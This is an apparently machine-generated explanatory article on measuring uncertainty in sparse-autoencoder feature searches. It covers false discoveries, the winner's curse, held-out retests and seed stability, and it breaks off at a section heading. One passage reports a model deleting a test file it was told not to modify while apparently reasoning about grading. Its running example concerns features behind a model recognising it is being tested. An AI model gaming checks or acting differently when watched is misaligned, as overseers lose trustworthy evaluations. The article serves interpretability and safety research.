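# How certain are features found by random search? Measuring and reporting uncertainty in model explanations

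## What it means for a random search to select a feature

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability break a trained neural network's internal activity into pieces that a person can understand, to work out how the network computes its outputs. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, describe this in statistical terms as decomposing a function with billions of parameters into a network of simpler functions and hidden variables. A large language model has too many such pieces for anyone to examine one by one, so researchers search by scoring many candidates, usually with software, and report the few that seem responsible for some behaviour.

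Chance affects almost every such search. A different seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), a different sample of text or more computation might have produced a different list of candidates. Deciding how far to trust the list involves several statistical questions, which require different evidence.

### Features, dictionaries and circuits

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A single position in that list, called a neuron, rarely has one clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that fired on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. So researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction or unit inside a network that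 someone has proposed as representing a concept or driving a behaviour.

Bricken and colleagues describe a feature, numbered A/1/3450, that fires on Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. Removing the feature while the model ran made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens.

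The feature came out of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the list of activations for one token, b a constant offset, dᵢ the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) the strength with which that feature is active. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activation, so most of the fᵢ are zero for any one token. An SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned. The dictionary that contains A/1/3450 has 4,096 features, for a layer of only 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues chose this size rather than deriving it from the model, and they trained other dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features.

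A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think carries out a task. In one much-studied task, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, is given a year and has to produce a later one. The proposed circuit is the set of connections through which the first year affects the model's choice of the second.

To rank features or connections, a search needs a number for how much each one matters, an attribution score. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define it by comparing two runs of the model. In the clean run the model reads a prompt x. In the patched run it reads the same prompt, but the researcher overwrites component e with the value that e takes on an altered prompt x′. The score is the difference:

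s(e, x, x′) = Y(patched run) − Y(clean run)

Y measures the behaviour, for instance the margin by which the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. If overwriting one connection cuts that margin from 3 to 1, the connection scores −2 on that prompt. Exact scoring takes two runs for every connection on every prompt, which is too much computation for a large model. Many searches instead estimate the score by multiplying the slope of the output with respect to the component by the change in the component's activation. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports using gradient attributions, which also rest on such slopes, to find causally important SAE features. Steering is a more direct test that changes a model's behaviour by raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model runs.

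### The search as a random procedure

In an invented example, a model has a dictionary of 32,768 features. In safety tests, its answers often include a remark that the scenario looks like a test, and its developers want to know which features make the model treat the scenario as a test. Trying every feature would take too much compute, so a program draws 2,000 candidates at random. It suppresses each candidate in turn on 100 prompts where the unaltered model makes the remark, and records the share of prompts on which the remark disappears. The 12 features with the highest shares become the nominated features, meaning those that a search returns as an explanation before any further testing.

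Dictionaries of this scale are ordinary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) used dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features. The question also arises in practice. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes suppressing ten SAE features connected with the model's recognition that it is being tested. Six of them came from what the card calls "ad-hoc methods", such as looking at which features were active when the model said it was in a test, so the ten were not a random draw.

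Any search of this kind can be written as a function:

S = A(D, r, B)

D is the data, both the text that trained the dictionary and the prompts in the experiment. The random choices are r. B is the search budget, the number of candidates, samples or interventions the search may use. A is the procedure with all its settings, such as the scoring rule and the decision to stop at 12, and S is the set of nominated features. S is a random set because the 100 prompts are a sample from a much larger population that the developers care about, and because r could have been different. Each feature j therefore has some probability πⱼ of belonging to S, and one run gives one draw of S. Fixing the seed makes that run repeatable but does not change πⱼ.

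Méloux and colleagues describe circuit discovery in much the same way. The target is a component's average score over the whole population of prompts, and the estimate is its average over a finite sample. A selection rule then uses these sample averages to choose a set of components, which can turn a small fluctuation into a visible difference in the set. If the twelfth-ranked feature removed the remark on 31 prompts and the thirteenth on 30, the developers will discuss the twelfth and not the thirteenth because of a single prompt.

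Chance first affects the results when the dictionary is trained. An SAE starts from random weights, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) notes that two SAEs trained on identical data with different seeds learn different features. Every later step depends on which features the SAE learned.

The result also depends on the sample of inputs, because a component can matter a great deal on one prompt and little on another. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With the slope-based estimate, it often exceeded the mean.

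A random search tests only the features it happens to draw. In the invented dictionary, a search that draws 2,000 of the 32,768 features has about a 6.1% chance of testing any given one. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) drew 300 random features from each dictionary and used three prompts per feature, though it did so to compare dictionaries, not to nominate features. Other searches choose candidates with a preliminary ranking that takes less work than testing. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of models that control robots, ranked features by their recorded activity and tested a small set from the top because intervention tests were resource-intensive. With such a ranking, the choice of features depends on the recordings instead of chance.

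Scoring also adds noise. A model usually picks each token partly at random, and a parameter called temperature sets how much, so the same prompt under the same intervention can produce different text. The weight-regularization experiments ran at a temperature of 0.7, and a second language model graded the results from 1 to 5. Anthropic's test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran at temperature 0, which removes only this source of variation.

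When a language model acts as judge, its scores can depend heavily on which example texts it is given. Van der Ben and colleagues studied pipelines in which one model describes each feature and another scores the description, using four scoring methods. With three of the methods, the ten best features under one random draw of example texts overlapped with the ten best under another draw about as much as expected by chance, or less. The average score over all features barely changed, so checking the average would not have revealed this instability.

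### Five things that "how confident are you?" can mean

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study that found activity in a dead fish because its statistics were uncorrected. The paper distinguishes error due to limited samples and random seeds from two other problems: several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well, or the researcher may have measured something other than what the claim is about. Using more prompts helps only with the first problem, so a single "confidence" figure for a feature means little unless the researcher states which of the three problems it covers.

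The probability that the search would select feature j again is πⱼ. It is usually estimated by the reappearance rate, the share of independent runs that find a matching feature. Its interpretation depends on what changes between runs. In the invented search, a feature that was selected every time it was a candidate would still reappear in only 6.1% of runs with a fresh draw of candidates, and about 47% of those draws would contain none of the original twelve features. Such a low rate reflects the limited number of candidates each run tries. A low rate is much more concerning if the 2,000 candidates stay the same and only the prompts change, because selection then depends heavily on the choice of prompts.

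The common measure for comparing whole lists is the Jaccard index, the size of the intersection of two sets divided by the size of their union. For example, two lists of 12 features that share 4 have a Jaccard index of 4/20, or 0.2. Retraining a dictionary changes the numbering of its features, so comparison also requires a rule for matching them. Bricken and colleagues chose the feature whose activations correlated most strongly with the original's. For the Arabic-script feature, they found a match with a correlation of 0.91 in a dictionary for a second model trained from a different seed.

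To test whether an effect is real, statisticians start from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the effect is absent. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

The choice of null hypothesis matters because "no effect at all" is too easy to reject. Almost any strong push on a model's activations changes its output somewhat. In Anthropic's experiment, even random features reduced the model's remarks about being tested, though by less than the chosen ones. A random-feature control compares the nominated features with randomly drawn ones, matched on properties such as activation frequency and size. It is one kind of null baseline, which is the result of the same procedure where the claimed structure is known to be absent.

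Testing 2,000 candidates creates 2,000 opportunities for a false alarm. The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false discovery across all the tests. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false discoveries among all those reported. If searches hold the FDR at 10%, then on average over many searches, at most a tenth of a search's reported findings are wrong.

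*How large is the effect?* A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, commonly 95%. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies a standard bound to intervention experiments. If each of n independently drawn prompts yields a score between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average lies within

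√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the measured one. For 100 prompts and 95% confidence this comes to 0.14. A feature that removed the remark on 30 of the 100 prompts would have a true share somewhere between 16% and 44%. Getting within 0.05 takes 738 prompts, or roughly 1.5 million steered runs for all 2,000 candidates. The bound is a cautious one, and a method that adapts to how much the scores actually vary cut the cost by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

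Where no formula exists, researchers can use the bootstrap. They draw new datasets from the original, with replacement, and repeat the analysis on each to see how much the result varies. Méloux and colleagues reran their entire discovery procedure on 100 such datasets.

The simple bound assumes that someone picked the feature and the number of prompts before seeing the results. But the search nominated the twelve features because they scored well, so their measured effects tend to exceed their true effects (the winner's curse). Measuring them again on data the search never used (a held-out retest) gives a fairer estimate.

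A feature can have a real and large effect but carry the wrong label. Anthropic suppressed features labelled "Fantasy / fiction" and "Lessons or tests from fate or God", among others, and deciding whether such a feature concerns safety tests or unreality in general takes further work.

Automated scores are weaker evidence on this than they look. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a common test, called fuzzing, in which a language model reads a feature's description and judges whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit it. On stored tests for 500 GPT-2 features, the language models reached an accuracy of 0.838, where guessing gives 0.5. A rule that ignored the description and only counted the marked tokens reached 0.969. That rule was given the number of marked tokens in the wrong examples, but a version without this information still scored 0.902 on 500 new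 features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

Chen does not show that published rankings of features are wrong. On excerpts cut without such giveaways, one scorer's predictions of a feature's activity had an average correlation of 0.331 with the actual activity when the scorer was given the right description, and 0.013 when it was given another feature's. Such scores can therefore be informative, provided that researchers also report the score that a rule that ignores the description would get on the same items.

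Recall is the share of the truly relevant features that a search finds, so it measures how much the search missed. The hypothetical search left 30,768 features untried. Because it drew features at random, we can estimate that if all twelve nominated features are real, there should be about 185 more among the untried ones. So either the developers have found about 6% of the relevant features, or some of the twelve are false.

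Even an exhaustive search can find only features that are in the dictionary. While studying an episode in which Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, Anthropic used a second method, which turns activations into short written summaries. On about 10% of the tokens, the summaries suggested that the model was reasoning about how its work would be graded. The SAE showed no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic leaned towards trusting the summaries and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature, in which case no amount of further searching would have found it.

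## How searching many candidates distorts error rates and effect sizes

The hypothetical search scored 2,000 candidate features on 100 prompts each and nominated the twelve with the highest scores. Suppose none of the 2,000 is related to the model's remark about being in a test. Because the model samples its words, the remark will still be missing from some of its answers when it answers the same prompts again, say 20% of them. An irrelevant feature then has a true score of 20%, and its measured score on 100 prompts has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points.

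Under these assumptions, an irrelevant feature has about a 0.6% chance of scoring 31% or more, so about twelve out of 2,000 irrelevant features will do so. The search would select those twelve and report scores of at least 31%, even though suppressing them has no effect.

A list of the top-scoring candidates from a search contains false discoveries, and its scores are too high. Statisticians correct these two problems separately, and correcting one can make the other worse.

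### Limiting false discoveries

A test at the 0.05 level passes an irrelevant feature up to 5% of the time, so testing 2,000 irrelevant features can produce about 100 false positives. Interventions are better evidence than correlations, but *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that they don't remove this multiple-testing problem when researchers try thousands of features.

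Real searches usually contain a few relevant features among many irrelevant ones. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives an example in which economists use SAE features to compare survey answers from two groups. Of about 10,000 features, 100 truly differ between the groups. Even if the tests detect all 100, they also wrongly flag 5% of the other 9,900, so 83% of the 595 findings are false.

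Selecting a fixed number of top-ranked features does not help, because the list will be full whether or not the dictionary contains anything relevant. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested the 150 highest-ranked SAE features in each of four settings. Between 605 and 1,453 features per setting had cleared the selection threshold, so the top 150 were bound to clear it, and the paper does not count this as a result.

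The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted family-wise error rate, α, by the number of tests, m, so a feature passes only if its p-value is at most α/m. The chance that at least one irrelevant feature passes cannot exceed the sum of each irrelevant feature's chance of passing, which is at most m × α/m = α. This holds whether or not the tests are independent.

For 2,000 candidates and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.000025. A feature in the invented search would have to remove the remark on 38 or 39 of the 100 prompts to pass. This stricter threshold lowers power, the probability of detecting a real effect. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given effect, the developers would need nearly four times as many prompts per feature as for a single test at 0.05.

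Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less severe standard for screening, where findings go on to further study and a few false leads do little harm. Their procedure limits the false discovery rate to a chosen level q:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ to p₍ₘ₎.
2. Start with the largest and compare each p₍ᵢ₎ with its own threshold, i × q/m.
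3. Stop at the first one that is at or below its threshold.
4. Report that feature and every feature with a smaller p-value.

If a feature passes whenever its p-value is at most t, at most about mt irrelevant features should pass. If r features pass in total, the share of these that are irrelevant is roughly mt/r or less. The procedure picks the largest t that keeps this ratio at or below q.

Benjamini and Hochberg applied their procedure to a trial of heart attack treatments with 15 comparisons, nine of which had p-values below 0.05. Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033 kept only the three smallest. The fourth smallest, 0.0095, was for a reduction in deaths. Their procedure kept this result because its threshold for the fourth p-value was 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.013. The fifth p-value, 0.0201, was above its threshold of 0.017, and all the larger ones were above theirs.

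In the invented search, reporting all twelve features at q = 0.05 requires the weakest of them to have a p-value of at most 12 × 0.05/2,000 = 0.0003. That means a score of at least 36, a little below the Bonferroni threshold.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, but independence is doubtful for SAE features. Carlson argues that these tests depend on one another in complicated ways, and estimates the dependence by resampling the data. This method limits the probability of k or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses k. Other researchers have adapted knockoffs (synthetic decoys for the real features) and e-values (measures of evidence that allow testing to stop at any time) to SAE features.

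### The winner's curse

These corrections decide which features pass, but do not change the scores of those that do. Let X₁, …, X_K be the errors in K scores, each normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let M be the largest of them. For any positive number s,

exp(s·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(sM)] ≤ E[exp(sX₁)] + … + E[exp(sX_K)] = K·exp(s²σ²/2)

The first inequality holds because the exponential function curves upwards. The second holds because exp(sM) is one of the terms in a sum of positive numbers. Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives E[M] ≤ (ln K)/s + sσ²/2, and the right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2 ln K)/σ, which gives

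E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln K)

For K = 2,000 this is about 3.9σ. The errors need not be independent, as Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, notes.

The true expected maximum of independent errors is noticeably lower than this bound unless K is very large. Many people still use the bound as an estimate, which DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, advise against unless K is "fantastically large". The last column below applies the expected maximum to the invented search, where σ is 4 points and irrelevant features average 20%.

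| Candidates tried | Upper bound | Expected maximum | Expected score of the best irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7σ | 1.0σ | 24% |
| 12 | 2.2σ | 1.6σ | 27% |
| 500 | 3.5σ | 3.0σ | 32% |
| 2,000 | 3.9σ | 3.4σ | 34% |
| 10,000 | 4.3σ | 3.9σ | 35% |

If some features matter more than others, a high score is partly deserved. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard model for this case. True effects vary around a mean μ with standard deviation s, measurement errors have standard deviation e, and both are normal. With independent errors, the best estimate of a candidate's true effect is then

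μ + h × (measured effect − μ), where h = s² / (s² + e²)

Suppose that true scores in the invented search have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of s = 3 points, with e = 4. Then h = 9/25 = 0.36, and measured scores have a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5 points. The best of 2,000 should score about 20 + 3.4 × 5 = 37%. Its true score is probably nearer 20 + 0.36 × 17 = 26%, so the measured score is 11 points too high. With 400 prompts per feature, e falls to 2 and the overstatement to about 4 points.

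The developers can estimate s from their own results by subtracting the error variance (16) from the variance of the measured scores (25). The normal model fits a dictionary only roughly, though. If most features do nothing and a handful have large effects, the formula will shrink the scores of that handful too much. Hu and Tang found that the normal version overstated how reliable the scores were when a few effects were extreme.

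They tested the theory on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of questions. In one check with 16 questions, the winners' measured advantage over the other rewrites was 5.0 points too high on average. Shrinking the measured advantage reduced this error to 0.6 points. In a later, preregistered experiment, each run reused the same questions for many rounds. Final scores on the reused questions exceeded accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 points when 16 questions were reused, and by 1 to 5 points when 256 were. These tests used instructions rather than features, so the size of the errors may not carry over to features.

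A significance threshold has a similar effect, since a feature is more likely to pass when its error happens to be positive. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that the relative exaggeration grows as power falls, and that the usual confidence interval contains the true value too rarely when power is below 50%. A stricter correction for false discoveries lowers power, so it can make the reported effects more exaggerated. Suppose a feature has a true score of 30%, 10 points above the baseline, and an error of 4 points. At the 0.05 level it passes about 80% of the time, and its measured effect then averages 11 points. At the Bonferroni level it passes only 6% of the time, and the average rises to 18 points.

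### Testing the nominated features again

Retesting the twelve nominated features on held-out prompts helps with both problems. The new prompts were not used to choose the features, so the correction is for only 12 tests, and the Bonferroni threshold rises from 0.000025 to 0.05/12 = 0.0042. Detecting a given effect then takes about half as many prompts as at the stricter threshold. The measurement errors are also new, so they no longer tend to inflate the effects of the features that the search picked. Twelve irrelevant features that averaged 32% in the search would average about 20% in the retest.

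Under Asiaee's simple bound, estimating the true scores of all twelve features to within 10 points, with 95% confidence for the whole set, takes 309 new prompts and about 3,700 runs of the model. Doing the same for all 2,000 candidates takes 565 prompts and 1.1 million runs.

Setting data aside for testing leaves less for the search. If the developers have only 200 suitable prompts, holding out half of them makes the search noisier and more likely to miss relevant features. Rare features are especially difficult to handle. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* divided 1,200 text sequences into 60% for training the SAE, 20% for selecting features and 20% for judging them. Its search first returned twelve "most selective" features, which responded to tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for an intervention test.

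Larger datasets can have the same problem. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on another 1,755. They then compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, and no group in the evaluation set had more than eleven prompts.

If the claim is that suppressing a feature changes behaviour, the retest has to suppress the feature. More data will not help if the retest measures something else. Guo and colleagues compared the effect of steering a feature with the effect predicted by a regression on its natural activity. For features selected by a statistical ranking, the estimated steering effect was typically 3 to 5% of the prediction. In one example, removing the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability that a model would answer "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised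 it from 0.349 to 0.403.

Unbiased estimates can also be noisy. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared corrections for experiments in which a company tries several options and adopts the best. When the options differed a lot, the uncorrected estimate did best, since noise rarely changed the winner. When they were similar, cross-fitting was best at removing bias. In cross-fitting, the researcher picks a winner on one part of the data, measures it on another, then swaps the parts and averages the results. The paper also distinguishes overstating the chosen option's effect from failing to choose the best option. Retesting the twelve corrects the overstatement but cannot recover a better feature that the search left out.

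If the developers use the retest to choose the best of the twelve features, the retest becomes a second search, and the winner's score is again biased upwards. With 100 new prompts and twelve equally good features, that score will be about 1.6 standard errors too high, or some 6 to 7 points. Confidence intervals that already allow for twelve features remain valid for the winner, but an unbiased estimate of its score requires a third set of prompts.

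It is easy to use held-out data for selection without noticing. *ESSI* (2026), a method for finding the SAE features that represent a visual concept, holds out 20% of the concept's images and keeps all patches from an image on the same side of the split. It then selects the smallest number of features whose accuracy on the held-out patches reaches 95% of the full dictionary's accuracy. This is a reasonable way to choose the number of features, but the held-out accuracy is no longer an independent check on the chosen set.

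Hu and Tang tested a small independent check by scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. The check took a tenth of the resources the loop used. It removed the average bias in the reported gains and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, but the remaining error is still as large as many of the gains. Confirmation did not lead to better choices. Loops that chose a rewrite on half of their questions and confirmed it on the other half ended, if anything, slightly below loops that kept the top scorer.

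### Unreported choices and early stopping

All of these corrections depend on the number of tests, which published results often understate. Suppose the developers ran their search at four layers and five strengths of suppression, for a total of 40,000 tests instead of 2,000, then reported only the best combination. If no feature is relevant, about 2,000 tests will pass at the 0.05 level instead of 100. The expected maximum error grows much more slowly, from 3.4σ to at most about 4.2σ. Unreported tests therefore distort the count of false discoveries far more than the size of the best effect.

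Choices such as prompt wording, layer and strength matter even when someone studies only one feature. If the feature is irrelevant and the developers try 20 independent combinations of these choices, they have a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the choices that multiply the number of combinations: prompt, model, sampling settings, retries, the method of reading the output, and the metric. Many are easy to vary and have no obvious default.

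Researchers can also go wrong when they run only one test. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes the "garden of forking paths", in which someone chooses the test after seeing the data. The developers might notice that a feature seems to work mainly on coding prompts, and then test it only on those prompts. They run one test, but they would have chosen a different one if the data had been different, so the p-value does not mean what it appears to mean. Reconstructing such choices afterwards is hard. *ForkSCOPE* cites a 2022 study in which Breznau and colleagues compared separate analyses by many teams. The choices they could identify explained 2.6% of the variation in results.

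Stopping rules cause similar problems. If the developers test irrelevant features one after another until one has a p-value below 0.05, they will always find one, after about 20 attempts on average. Testing a single feature repeatedly also raises the false-alarm rate, from 5% to about 14% if they check a two-sided test five times at equal intervals and stop at the first significant result.

Adding runs after an unclear result is a milder form of the same problem. Hu and Tang planned four seeds for one experiment, found an inconclusive difference and added four more. They reported the extension and called the combined p-values exploratory, so readers can give them less weight.

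Asiaee proposes confidence sequences for experimenters who check their results repeatedly as data come in. These intervals are valid at every sample size at once, so an experimenter can stop at any point. They do not account for other features or settings that the researcher tried but did not report.

A written plan helps with these hidden choices. Carlson recommends fixing the dictionary independently of the data under study, and notes that a researcher can easily register this choice in advance. Guo and colleagues state which analyses they specified beforehand, and label the "Turkish" example as one they chose later. The held-out retest also deals with most hidden choices if the developers fix the feature, layer, strength, prompts and scoring rule before they look at the new data. It then doesn't matter how many combinations they tried on the old data. But if they try three strengths in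 the retest, they have to correct for 36 tests.

### Results as a function of budget

Because the winner's curse grows with the number of candidates, a larger search budget makes a search look better even when it finds no better candidate. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured this effect in Orcetra, their own software for finding a good prediction model within a time limit (AutoML). Orcetra had beaten two established competitors on 57.1% of 513 datasets. But it scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best score, while the competitors used the test data only once. It also ran for a median of 120 seconds, despite a 60-second limit.

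When Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults and reran a sample of the datasets, Orcetra's share of wins on that sample fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Choosing on the test data accounted for 4.8 points of the fall, and unequal computing time for most of the rest. One of the original comparisons had a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁴⁶, which showed that Orcetra's advantage was consistent, but a faulty procedure can also produce a consistent advantage.

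They then measured the selection bias directly. For each dataset, they took the best test score among the first K candidates and subtracted the test score of the candidate they would have chosen using separate validation data. Averaged over 58 datasets, the difference was 0.11 percentage points of accuracy for 2 candidates, 0.13 for 10 and 0.27 for 80. The bound σ√(2 ln K) had given 1.30 points.

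The gap arises mainly because all candidates were scored on the same test rows. An unusually hard set of rows lowers every score and does not affect which candidate wins, so the only noise that can affect the selection comes from the candidates' disagreements. Also, the bound concerns the winner's lead over an average candidate, whereas the measurement compares the winner with a candidate that was already well chosen. Finally, the calculation assumed 40 candidates, while the median search reached 16, but this difference changes the bound only a little.

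Results also vary a lot around the average. In a related comparison on 79 datasets, the bias was zero for two thirds and as high as 3.25 points for one. Zhang and Zhao still recommend the bound as a quick check that needs only the test-set size and the number of candidates. They advise readers not to trust a lead smaller than the bound.

We can't assume that the factor of five between the bound and the measurement applies to feature searches. The invented search also used the same prompts for every feature, so differences in prompt difficulty would partly cancel. But the language model generated new text for each feature, and the noise from that does not cancel. Hu and Tang's model predicts a larger winner's curse when more of the noise is specific to each candidate.

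*Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019), a paper on language processing, recommended reporting the best validation score a researcher should expect after n attempts, for a range of n, instead of only the best score found. It showed that the ranking of models can depend on n, so comparing them at a single n may mislead.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, found that the proposed estimate was biased, usually downwards, and gave poor confidence intervals. The estimate treats the n attempts as draws with replacement from the scores already seen, so the same score can be drawn more than once. With three scores of 10, 20 and 30, the estimated best of three is 26.7. Averaging the best score over all distinct sets of n attempts avoids the bias and gives 30 in this example.

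For a feature search, such a curve would show the best score expected after 10, 100 or 1,000 candidates. It would rise even if the dictionary contained nothing relevant. In the invented search, noise alone raises the expected best score from 24% with 4 candidates to 34% with 2,000. The developers could plot the winners' retest scores beside this curve. If the features were irrelevant, these scores would stay at about 20% however many candidates the developers tried.

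## Repeating the search with different random seeds

The twelve nominated features come from a single dictionary, and an SAE trained with a different seed would have learned a different dictionary. Retesting the features on new prompts does not show whether they arose by chance from the choice of seed. To measure this, researchers train several SAEs on the same model with different seeds and count how many features appear in more than one.

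### Matching features between dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. On the language model Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared about 30% of their features. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, two SAEs with 32,768 features each shared 42%.

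These percentages depend on the rule for deciding that two features match. An SAE stores two directions for each feature. The decoder direction, dᵢ in the earlier formula, is what the feature adds to the reconstruction, and the encoder direction determines how strongly the feature responds to a token. Researchers usually compare directions by their cosine similarity,

cos(d, d′) = (d · d′) / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

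which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Paulo and Belrose set the threshold at 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. That sounds lenient, but unrelated directions rarely come this close in a space with many dimensions. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.036. By the bound σ√(2 ln K), the best of 16,384 random candidates should reach at most about 0.16 on average.

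The baseline can be higher in practice because the mean of a model's activations is often far from zero, which gives them a common component. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, clustered activations from Pythia 160M and found an average cosine of 0.36 between the cluster centres, which fell to 0.002 once they subtracted the mean activation. Dictionaries whose features stay close to such centres will look alike unless researchers subtract the mean first.

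The matching rule also has to decide which features to pair. Suppose feature A1 in one dictionary has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with feature B1 in the other and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.2 with B2. If each feature takes its nearest neighbour, A1 and A2 both match B1. Paulo and Belrose instead used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In this example, it would pair A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65, because the other possible pairing totals only 1.1. They ran the algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

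With nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of one SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. That share fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Larger SAEs overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

### Reappearance rates across 96 dictionaries

Two runs give an average for a dictionary, but say little about any one feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They took one run as the reference and looked for each of its features in the other 95. The estimated reappearance rate of feature i is

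p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N

where N = 95 and Xᵢ is the number of runs with a feature whose decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with the original. If the seeds are independent, Xᵢ follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 95 tosses of a coin with bias pᵢ.

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, with relatively few in between. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

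This rate measures only how often a feature reappears when the SAE is retrained. To be nominated again, the feature must also be drawn as a candidate and score well. If the developers in the hypothetical search retrained their SAE and drew 2,000 new candidates, a feature with a 0.75 chance of reappearing would have at most a 4.6% chance of being nominated again.

The shares of stable and unstable features depend on how the SAE limits the number of active features. An L1 SAE penalises the total activation. TopK keeps the k largest activations for each token, and BatchTopK applies the same limit across a batch of tokens. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

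| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

These shares are approximate. For TopK dictionaries of the same size on the same layer, another table in the paper gives 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable.

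The L1 dictionaries were the most stable but reconstructed the activations least accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 more stable than TopK. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite on Pythia 160M, where matched TopK features had an average cosine similarity of 0.80. For each SAE type, they chose the settings that gave the highest agreement between runs, which by itself biases the scores upwards. Brzozowski and Chung mention that different numbers of dead features, which never activate, could also explain the conflict.

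More training did not remove the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

The researchers also tested how much stable and unstable features matter to the model by masking them, which means setting their activations to zero. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, so they masked four unstable features for every stable one. Masking the unstable features barely reduced explained variance, while masking a quarter as many stable ones reduced it substantially. The results were similar when they fed the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token.

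The automatically generated descriptions of the two groups also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Unstable features tended to respond to spelling, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones responded more often to grammar and meaning.

### Why the studies give different rates

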